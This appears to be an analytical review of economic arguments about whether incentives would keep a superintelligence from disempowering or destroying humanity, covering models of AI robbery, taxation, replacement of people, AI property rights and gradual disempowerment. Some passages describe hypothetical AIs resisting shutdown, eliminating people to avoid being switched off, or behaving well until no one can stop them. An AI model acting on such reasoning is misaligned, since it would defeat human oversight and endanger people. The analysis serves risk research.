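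Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that trade will pay enough to live on. After cars arrived, a horse could still pull a cart. But if its work was worth $3 a day and its hay cost $5, its owner lost $2 a day by keeping it. The number of horses in the United States fell from around 20 million in the 1910s to a few million by about 1960. It has since recovered somewhat, largely because people enjoy riding and will pay to keep horses that couldn't earn their hay by pulling carts.

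Optimists sometimes reply that a superintelligence would have the whole solar system and could easily leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could afford it, but that doesn't mean he would give it to anyone who asked. People also couldn't buy the sunlight unless they could use it to make something that the AI couldn't make with fewer resources itself.

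An AI would give up so little by sparing people that even a very slight concern for them would be enough to protect them, but Yudkowsky doesn't think developers know how to create that concern. He rejects the narrower claim that the size of the solar system would protect people from an AI that didn't care about them at all, and he is right to. But he assumes the AI could easily seize the sunlight, when doing so could take a lot of resources.

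### When robbery does not pay

The most detailed economic case for premise 5 is *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026). Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, accepts several of the pessimists' assumptions. His superintelligence wants as many resources as it can get and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He works out when it would do better to buy the zinc, take some of it or take it all.

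In his simplest model, governments are still strong enough to punish the AI. The AI would rather steal than pay, but it would rather pay than be punished. The threat works only if punishing the AI costs people less than putting up with the theft. Suppose the AI wants some zinc, and stealing it would cost people 50. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs 30, they will do it, so the AI will buy the zinc. If it costs 70, they won't, and the AI will steal. Even a law-abiding society might therefore tolerate many small thefts by AIs, as it tolerates some shoplifting.

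Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their zinc production to the territory of an AI that takes less. An AI that took everything would have one very good year followed by many poor ones, so a patient AI would take little enough that people stayed. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another way rivals could help. An AI that tried to turn the whole world into paperclips would threaten the other AIs, which would have good reason to stop it.

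Whether rivalry protects people depends on what the rivals want. Thompson acknowledges that they might collude, in which case people would have nowhere to go. The rivals could also respect each other's territory and do as they liked inside their own. In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed a treaty dividing newly discovered lands outside Europe. The treaty made war between the two less likely, but it didn't protect the people already living in those lands. The threat of moving away also works only against an AI that wants what people make, since one that wanted their land would benefit if they left.

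### Taxing people instead of taking everything

In Thompson's third model, a single AI rules everywhere and nobody can escape. He argues that the AI would still have what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, the stake that a ruler who lives off a population has in keeping it productive. A bandit who passes through a village once may as well take everything, but if he lives there and takes everything this year, the villagers will plant little for the next.

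Suppose the AI gets *S* in the first year by taking everything. In each later year it gets only *s*, because people have little reason to produce what they can't keep. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* every year. If the AI's discount factor is *δ*, taxing people for ever is worth

*T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *δ*)

and taking everything is worth

*S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

Taxing is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) gives *T* ≥ *S* − *δS* + *δs*, which rearranges to

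*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left-hand side is the fall in the AI's income after a robbery, discounted by one year. The right-hand side is the income the AI gives up this year by taxing people instead of robbing them.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the condition becomes 90*δ* ≥ 60, so the AI taxes people if its discount factor is at least 0.67. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110.

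Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. It might commit to a fixed tax rate, as some kings did, because people produce more when they know how much they can keep. He also warns about proposals to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals. If such an AI became very powerful, it would have less reason to leave people anything.

Taxation in this model could be brutal. Thompson says the same reasoning covers slavery, and that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased their output over time. People would survive but be disempowered. The AI would have no obvious reason to support anyone who consumed more than they produced, such as the very old, unless neglecting them made everyone else work less.

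### Replacing people with machines

Thompson concludes that the AI will take everything only if people can't punish it, they can't escape from it, and it is impatient. But the AI he describes can only tax people or ruin them. It can't replace them with machines to get income from the resources they use.

The following extension, which is not Thompson's, adds that option. Suppose the AI can pay a one-off cost, *K*, for machines that take over people's land and energy and yield *R* every year, starting immediately. Replacing people is then worth

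*R*/(1 − *δ*) − *K*

Taxing people is at least as good as replacing them if

*K* ≥ (*R* − *T*)/(1 − *δ*)

The right-hand side is the present value of the extra income from the machines. If *R* is 60 and *K* is 100, with *T* still at 40, the condition becomes 100 ≥ 20/(1 − *δ*), which is true only if *δ* is at most 0.8. The AI therefore keeps people only if its discount factor is between 0.67 and 0.8. The table shows what each option is worth to it:

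| Discount factor | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **110** | 80 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 130 | **160** | 140 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | **500** |

An AI that cares about the distant future has less reason to plunder people but more reason to replace them, because it is willing to pay for machines now in return for a higher income later. The very patient AI that Thompson finds reassuring therefore has the most reason to replace people.

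With these numbers, if the AI can rob people first and then build the machines, taxing people is no longer its best option even when *δ* is between 0.67 and 0.8. It would take 100 in the first year, spend it all on machines and receive 60 a year from the second year onwards. This is better than taxing people whenever *δ* is above 0.67, and below 0.67 the AI would rob them anyway. More expensive machines would make people safer: if *K* were 150, taxing people would again be the best option for discount factors between 0.67 and 0.82.

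The outcome is much better for people if the machines yield less than people pay in tax. If *R* were 30, the AI would do better to tax people than to replace them, however patient it was, and Thompson's conclusion would hold. But machines could be less productive than people and still be worth more to the AI, because it would get everything they produced. If people produce 100 a year and pay 40 in tax, machines that produced only 60 would give the AI 20 more a year than people do.

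Machines would probably also become cheaper and better over time. An AI could tax people for decades and then replace them when *R* became high enough or *K* low enough, so a long period of peaceful coexistence would not show that people were safe. The extension assumes that people and machines compete for the same resources. If the machines could work in deserts or in space, the AI could collect income from both, and it would need to get rid of people only if it ran short of room for more machines.

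*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar result without assuming that AIs plan ahead. In its model, families of AI systems compete to copy themselves, and the fastest become the most common. Systems in the same family share software and equipment, so one fault can disable many of them at once. If people mainly repair the systems that have helped them, helpful families are more likely to recover. Natural selection can then favour helpful AIs, even though helping people takes resources they could have used to copy themselves.

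That insurance becomes less valuable as AIs learn to repair themselves. People may also stop trying to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones, because whoever checks does all the work while everybody shares the benefit. Even if selection still favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for humanity to survive. However, Lo and Zhao also find that AIs that can't recover without people can't drive humanity to extinction, because the AIs decline along with the people who repair them. This result depends on simplified assumptions, but it supports premise 5 as long as AI needs people to keep it running.

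### Making the AI pay in advance

In Thompson's last model, which looks the least promising for people, the AI is too strong to resist and has only one chance to take anything from them, so it has no interest in keeping them productive. But people decide how much zinc to produce before the AI decides what to do. If they produce a lot, the AI will steal all of it, but if they produce only what they need to live, there is hardly anything to steal, and an AI that wants more has to pay for it in advance.

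The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Suppose a delivery of zinc will be worth 50 to the AI after subtracting what it pays, and that it could gain 30 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if its discount factor for the period until delivery is at least 30/50, or 0.6. If its discount factor is lower, it will leave people alone, though they will be poor.

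People can threaten to withhold only what they haven't made yet, not things that already exist, such as farmland, sunlight and zinc ore. The threat also fails if the AI can force people to work, as a slave-owner does. Even if people aren't worth robbing, they may still be in the AI's way. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution, and suggests that they could pay it to stop. But it isn't clear what they could offer it if it needs nothing from them.

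### An AI that cannot trust its helpers

Gans, the economist who argued that a superintelligence would have no reason to strike first at people who found it valuable, had earlier given a different reason for it to restrain itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017) models a world in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. An AI that makes paperclips starts with no power, and to gain any, it has to switch on a second AI that specialises in acquiring power. The second AI would then be stronger and could take the first one's resources, including the metal for its paperclips, so the first AI has a reason not to switch it on.

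The paperclip maker therefore has the same problem with its helper that people have with AI, so it leaves the helper switched off. It would still switch on a helper that only researched better ways to make paperclips, because it could cut off that helper's resources at any time. Without the power to take things, the paperclip maker would have to get everything through voluntary trade, and its existence would leave people no worse off.

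To avoid this problem, the paperclip maker might program its helper to hand over whatever it gained and then switch itself off. Gans doubts that this would work because the helper, like Bostrom's AI that kept recounting its 32 paperclips, could never be certain that it had finished. The helper would therefore keep using resources that the paperclip maker wanted.

Gans acknowledges that his conclusion depends on an AI being unable to improve itself without creating a different AI. If it could become more powerful and keep its original goals, improving itself would pose no threat to it, and he says his paper can't settle whether this is possible. Thompson assumes that a superintelligence could control its helpers. An AI might also avoid some of the problem by making exact copies of itself, since they would share its goal of making paperclips.

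The paperclip maker in Gans's model is also certain that a powerful helper would take everything. Suppose it could safely make 10,000 paperclips alone, or switch on a helper and make 1,000,000 if the helper stayed loyal but none if it didn't. It would expect to make more paperclips with the helper if it thought the chance of loyalty was above 1%. Gans's argument is essentially premise 3 applied to an AI, and it has the same weakness.

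### Property and contracts for AIs

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make peace more profitable for both sides. At present, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it at any time. An AI with different goals would expect this and try to prevent it, and people would then try harder to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma:

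| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| **People attack** | People get 5,000, AI gets 0 | 1,000 each |

A law against switching off AIs would not reliably end this dilemma. The law would have drawbacks for people, so an AI might expect them to repeal it as soon as they could. A peace treaty would also be unreliable, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other.

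Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, which companies already have. An AI could then trade a medical discovery for computing power, and a court could enforce the agreement. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than the 5,000 that either side could get from a successful attack. A side that attacked would lose all its future trades.

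This total values an exchange in the distant future as highly as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but it could also mean that no number is enough. With a discount factor of *δ* between one exchange and the next, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If the two sides traded once a year, they would have to be extraordinarily patient. If they traded every day, a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 would be enough. AIs and people might make millions of deals a day, so the condition could be easy to meet, provided that people still had something to sell.

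Peace would also require trust, because even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side should attack if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, the AI does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks people are at least 50% likely to keep it too. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights early would show AIs that people intend to cooperate.

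They support the proposal with research on trade between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is reasonable evidence that trade can reduce conflict, but neither side in these cases could have replaced the other with machines.

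Property rights could also make an AI more dangerous, because it could use its earnings to buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer needed peace with humans. Salib and Goldstein agree that this could make an eventual conflict worse. They would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private, and they would impose heavy penalties on an AI that tried to become too powerful. Punishment is more likely to deter an AI that could lose property to a fine than one that expects its owner to delete it anyway.

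Some experts worry that such rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict, and that courts could balance an AI's rights against people's safety as they balance human rights against each other. Courts might settle whether people are allowed to use the switch, but a superintelligence might be able to stop them from reaching it.

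*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI permanent ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. One reason the paper gives for a superintelligence to keep its side of the bargain once it had those rights is that AIs would want the law to protect them from each other as well as from people. But AIs could agree to respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's, as Spain and Portugal did when they colonized the Americas.

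### When one side is sure to win

Bengio argues that deals work only when neither side can be confident enough of defeating the other, and he doubts that this would be true between people and a superintelligence. He adds that an AI that could do physical work through robots would have a clear incentive to get rid of humanity so that nobody could ever switch it off.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which two sides are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect to get 40% by fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. Suppose instead that the AI had a 99% chance of winning. It could expect about 79% from a war, so people could still offer it 80% and keep the rest. Even an AI that was almost certain to win could therefore prefer a deal, because it would avoid the destruction.

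But if the war would destroy only 1% of resources, the AI could expect to get about 98% by fighting, so a deal could leave people with no more than about 2%. If the AI were certain to win and the war did no damage, people would have nothing to bargain with. Bengio's objection is therefore strongest if an AI could be sure of winning with little damage, for example by using a disease that killed people but left power stations and factories intact.

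Salib and Goldstein also accept that a sufficiently powerful AI would gain nothing from cooperation. If the first AIs considered for rights were already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." But they expect most AIs to remain less powerful than this for a long time. People could also make conquest more damaging to an AI, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if it attacked. Losing that production would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people, but the AI could prepare by stockpiling chips or disabling the system first.

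The balance of power could also change after the two sides made a deal. If people expected the AI to become much stronger, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win, and the AI would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. They think the profits from trade could deter both sides from attacking. But if the AI were also learning to do without human labour, those profits would shrink as its chances of winning improved.

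## Whether an economy needs people

The dead-customers version of the incentive argument assumes that companies can't make money unless people buy what they make. A bakery does depend on human buyers, but other companies can also be paying customers. If machines did all the work and businesses could prosper by selling to each other, losing human buyers would not bankrupt them. People could then lose their role as workers and customers without any deliberate attack by an AI.

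### Companies that sell to each other

Suppose a mine, a chip maker and a data centre are fully automated and trade only with each other. The mine sells ore to the chip maker, the chip maker sells chips to the data centre, and the data centre sells the mine the computing that runs its robots. In the first year, 100 units of computing produce 100 tonnes of ore, which become 100 chips, which provide 110 units of computing. If the companies reinvest the whole surplus, they grow by 10% a year and are about 117 times as large after 50 years. Statisticians would record this as economic growth, because chips for a data centre count as investment, although nobody has consumed anything.

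The economist Anton Korinek accepts this possibility in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describing an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines." By contrast, *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) presents a Marxian model in which profit collapses when human labour disappears. But the model assumes that only human labour creates surplus value, while in the example the extra ten units of computing are produced without any human labour.

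The example shows that such a loop could run, but not why anyone would build one. The blogger Scott Alexander addressed that question in his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its batteries power a car that takes a child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each replacement is profitable. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, and the batteries power lorries that carry raw materials for other automated companies.

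Alexander raised two good objections to his own scenario. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to companies that sell to people, so every chain of sales should end with a person. People also financed the first companies, so people should be the ultimate shareholders. He thought a loop of companies trading with each other could still form by accident if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from consumers and each slightly misjudged what the next one wanted. Two automated pricing programs did once push the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million, but a pricing error is much less than a self-sustaining economy. Alexander didn't expect his scenario to happen, because he thought superintelligence would arrive before anyone had built an economy around it.

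### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario driven by competition rather than accident. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other. Factories whose robots can build almost anything join them, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

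For a while people get cheap goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve people, no one can shut them down, because their facilities are too well defended and people depend on them too much.

Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks and regulators keeping up for longer. The story ends the same way each time because the competitive pressure doesn't depend on who automates what first. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off. If he is right, fixing one company's AI would achieve little.

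### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from companies to governments and culture. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
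3. As AI takes over the work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will be better at earning the reward.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company that grows rich without workers can lobby for laws that suit it.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

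The second step is the most important. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and people have money to spend mainly because employers need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers to survive, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not. AI could end this dependence on people without being misaligned in the usual sense, since every system could be doing what its owner asked.

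*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is fair, because people losing their jobs would still have votes, and they could strike or block new data centres well before companies could do without them. The scenario is more plausible if the losses come slowly, or if cheap goods and generous payments keep most people content until they have little leverage.

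### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live on income that hardly depends on their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in the position of an oil state, which gains little revenue by educating people it doesn't need to tax. It quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

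Norway did better than either. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but the country had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Such income therefore allows a government to neglect people but doesn't force it to. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend according to the threats they face. Automated police and soldiers would reduce those threats, so AI could be worse for citizens than oil. Oil also runs out, and extracting it requires workers.

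The comparison with oil states is much better evidence for disempowerment than for extinction. Even in Equatorial Guinea, the bad example, child deaths more than halved. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong doubted the usual account of oil states and added that an AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous in more direct ways.

### How wages can fall below the cost of food

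Comparative advantage means that people will probably always have something to sell, but, as with the cart horse, it may not earn them enough to live on. Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, sets out the economics in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He starts with a standard formula for a country's output:

*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ*W*ᶜ

Here *L* is labour, *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. If AI can do any job, each AI worker adds to *L* just as a person does. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is *aY*/*L*.

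Suppose that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and that a person earns $100 a day. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about $6. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage falls only to about $50, and doubling the level of technology would bring it back to $100.

But that worker may still go hungry, because the supply of land hasn't grown. The rent on a field rises about 500-fold and the wage halves even before technology improves, so land becomes 1,000 times as expensive relative to wages. If renting enough land to feed one person used to cost 1% of a wage, it now costs ten times the wage. A general improvement in technology doesn't make land more affordable, since it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. Farmers would have to grow the same food on less than a tenth of the land before a worker could afford enough to eat.

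Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within a century. He expects innovation to hold wages up for some time, but not forever, because technology must eventually reach physical limits.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. In his model, no employer pays a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Total wages are still at least as high as before AI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before. In an efficient economy they could not gain by moving there, so they must already earn at least that much outside.

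This proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if land or energy is also scarce, the people in the zone have to compete with AI companies for it. He replies that wages and income from land would still rise combined, and that people own the land. But wages alone could still fall, leaving people who own no land worse off.

Wages may also be a poor warning of what is coming, because several good decades for workers would not show that the next one would be good. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) measures how readily employers switch between workers and AI when one becomes cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. AI reduces workers' share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but reduces their wages only if it is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more while their share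 of income shrinks. In one of Korinek's simulations, wages rise until machines do about 80% of all tasks, because people are scarce in the remaining tasks, and then plummet.

### From poverty to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable but have almost no say in the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because automated companies outbid them for land and energy or stop maintaining the supply chains that feed them. Kulveit and colleagues write that this could "plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes."

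The arguments for this last step, human extinction, are much less developed than those for the earlier steps. Drago and Laine give it two sentences, calling it the absolute worst case. Critch's stories end with farmland, drinking water and oxygen running out, but he doesn't explain why people couldn't keep enough to sustain even a small population.

High prices alone would probably not kill everyone. The poor would starve first, while people who owned land or shares in AI companies would survive. Even in a catastrophe where people could afford only 0.1% of today's farmland, that land would feed about eight million of them at today's yields.

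Damage to the environment would be harder for the rich to escape. Suppose automated industry ran on fusion reactors and increased the world's energy use by 10% a year, the growth rate in the example of the mine. In roughly 90 years, energy use would rise from about 20 terawatts today to match the rate at which the Earth absorbs energy from sunlight, and the waste heat would warm the surface by more than 50°C. Machines need cooling too, so companies might stop growing or move into space before then. But people would die at temperatures that many machines could tolerate. This could happen only if governments were unable or unwilling to limit industry for decades, which depends on how much power people still have.

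### Living on capital

The most direct reply is that people don't need wages if they own the machines. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards soar. Their company aims to automate all work, which gives them a commercial interest in this view, but the view is consistent with what Barnett wrote about wages, because he never claimed people would starve.

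Barnett and colleagues compare future humanity to the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, but citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including pensions of at least $5,700 a month and retirement from the age of 50. They think a tenfold rise in GDP is a conservative estimate for a world with thousands of robots per person. In the United States, that could fund payments of more than $150,000 a year to everyone aged 18 or over. Most families already own a home or a pension fund, and in such a rich world even a small investment might provide a good income.

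This reply depends on property rights lasting. Qatari citizens can live on other people's work because the state enforces rules about who gets what. If robots did the policing as well as the work, shareholders would receive dividends only as long as the robots, or whoever controlled them, kept respecting their claims. The same would be true of landowners. The law has protected property in many countries for centuries, which is evidence that property rights would last, but humans enforced the law throughout that time.

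People's share of the economy could also shrink without anyone breaking the law. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to fund mathematical research for its own sake. He argues that if the charity held 0.1% of the world's money, people would still direct nearly all of the economy. But suppose all capital earns 10% a year, people spend half of their return, and the charity reinvests its entire return. The charity would own half the world's capital after about 150 years. By then people's capital would have grown more than 1,000-fold, so they could still live comfortably and afford to bid for land, but they would have less influence over the economy.

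### Taxes and votes

Many people own almost nothing, and Barnett and colleagues admit that some of them might starve without help. They consider the risk small in rich democracies, where public social spending has risen over the past century from less than 10% of GDP to between 15% and 35%. Wealthy people would presumably have stopped this increase if they could. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

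The tax rate required might be low. If output rose tenfold, a 2% tax would raise as much as a 20% tax does today. Drago and Laine doubt that governments will redistribute much, and cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that found that only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics had ever reduced it greatly. But a government in a much richer world could feed everyone while leaving inequality almost as high as before.

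It is less certain that a state would choose to support people whose labour it doesn't need. States already do this through pensions and disability benefits, but pensioners vote and have working relatives, and governments have so far needed most of the population for something. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Citizens can vote out a government that cuts their income, but the vote takes effect only if officials and soldiers, or the machines that replace them, comply with it.

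Countries without AI companies would have little to tax, so their people would rely on foreign governments they could not vote for. Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance to citizens of high-income democracies, and most people live elsewhere.

### Work that people want from people

Some customers may always prefer a human teacher, nurse or musician. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss the "relational sector", where customers pay partly for contact with a person, as a candidate for what AI can't make plentiful. Restrepo agrees that hospitality and live performance might never be automated, but he thinks pay for such work would remain below the cost of the computing needed to replace it, because a higher wage would make replacement worthwhile.

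Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but somebody has to pay for the school. Teachers, cooks and musicians in a town can serve each other, but they can't pay for the electricity and farmland they need unless people outside the town buy their services. The demand for their work therefore has to come from people who own capital or receive public money. A preference for human company could spread that income more widely, but it can't replace property rights or a working welfare state.

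### AI that warns its owners

When Critch published his stories, readers asked why well-aligned AI systems would let such events happen. An automated chief executive that served its shareholders would presumably warn them that the company was helping to make the planet uninhabitable. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Keeping people alive would cost a tiny fraction of such an economy's output, and the same AI systems could help companies negotiate an agreement to share the cost.

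Critch answered that the board might have given up the chance to hear the warning. In his scenario, the AI at first consults the board regularly, but this makes the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells it to consult them less. The AI warns that it will then serve them less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but none manages to arrange it. Critch therefore thinks research on bargaining between companies matters more than making each AI a little more obedient.

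His answer convincingly explains how directors could lose track of their own companies, but it is less convincing about extinction. A shortage of food or oxygen would be obvious to everyone, including the richest shareholders, and would threaten all of them at once. They would have strong reason to agree to stop, provided their AI systems still obeyed them.

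## How writers on catastrophic risk have treated incentives

Most writers on catastrophic risk from AI see self-interest as a source of danger, whereas the incentive argument relies on it for safety. These writers differ mainly in how much of the danger they trace to self-interest.

### From a race to a numbered premise

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a general audience. Most of its 15 chapters cover what a superintelligence could do, what goals it would have and how people might control it. Incentives come late, when Bostrom discusses the race between rival projects in chapter 14. The order makes sense given his view that one project might get far enough ahead to dominate the world, after which customers and competitors would no longer matter.

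An earlier passage in the book bears more directly on premise 2, that danger would become apparent in time. Bostrom imagines years in which smarter systems keep proving safer. For example, smarter driverless cars crash less often. Industries and careers come to depend on more capable AI, and people who urge caution have by then raised many false alarms. Then someone builds a system clever enough to behave well until nobody can stop it. People in the market have learned from experience that smarter systems are safer, so they mistake this one, which matters most, for the safest yet.

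The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made incentives a numbered premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them. He estimated the probability of six steps by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
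|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
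| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Neither figure is an estimate of the probability of extinction, because people could survive the loss of power in step 5.

An optimist can accept step 2, even though it sounds like the reverse of the incentive argument, because few people doubt that capable AI would be profitable. The total also depends fairly little on this step. Making it certain would raise the total from 5% to 6.4%, and halving its probability would lower the total to 2.6%. The optimist disagrees mainly with step 5, which depends on whether people could correct the problem. Carlsmith allows a 60% chance that the power-seeking would stop short of disempowering nearly everyone. Someone with more faith in markets and regulators might put step 5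 at 4% instead of 40%, which would reduce the total to about 0.5%.

### Competition as a cause of harm

Andrew Critch and David Krueger gave social and economic conditions a larger place in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They consider an AI that would change the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. They list five ways in which a misaligned system of this kind might come into use:

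- Developers fail to coordinate with each other.
- Nobody recognises how powerful the system is.
- Nobody recognises that it is misaligned.
- It gets out against its developers' wishes.
- Somebody releases it knowingly.

Premise 1, that no developer gains from extinction, helps only with the last of these. Critch and Krueger also describe four social conditions that make such events more likely. Two of them, unsafe races between developers and the displacement of human workers, are economic. The other two are people's growing dependence on machines and poor public discussion of the danger.

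Critch expects the market to reduce some of the risk. He has argued that companies have good commercial reasons to make one system obey one customer. He worries more about many systems serving many people whose aims conflict, because no single customer will pay to solve that problem.

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell sort risks by who is responsible. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types: nobody in particular is responsible, the AI's effects are bigger than its makers expected, the effects are worse than they expected, the makers knowingly allow harm, criminals use AI as a weapon, and states use AI as a weapon. The profit motive is most obvious when a company knows that its product causes widespread harm and keeps selling it. Critch's production web belongs to the type where nobody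 in particular is responsible. The distinction matters for premise 2 because a court can punish a company that knowingly does harm, but would struggle to find a defendant in the production web.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside divide the risks into four main categories: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They treat malicious use as intended harm and organisational risks as accidents. The AI race category covers harm caused by the competitive situation people are in, even if they are neither malicious nor careless. They recommend making developers liable for harm as a remedy for malicious use, but for the race they recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, all of which require governments.

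### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligence that escapes human control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken society until it can no longer recover. In her example, AI contributes to manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic instability and violations of people's rights. Society could survive each of these alone, but together they leave it unable to withstand a shock it would once have survived. Accumulative risk has much in common with gradual disempowerment, although Kasirzadeh's example ends in collapse.

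A decisive catastrophe might leave customers, courts and insurers no time to react. An accumulative one would leave plenty of time, and its component harms are the kind that courts and regulators deal with every day, so premise 2 is most convincing for accumulative risk. But each harm would be an externality of something profitable, and no single company could prevent the collapse by stopping. Still, the collapse of a civilisation would probably leave survivors, so accumulative risk is less likely to lead to extinction than to lesser catastrophes.

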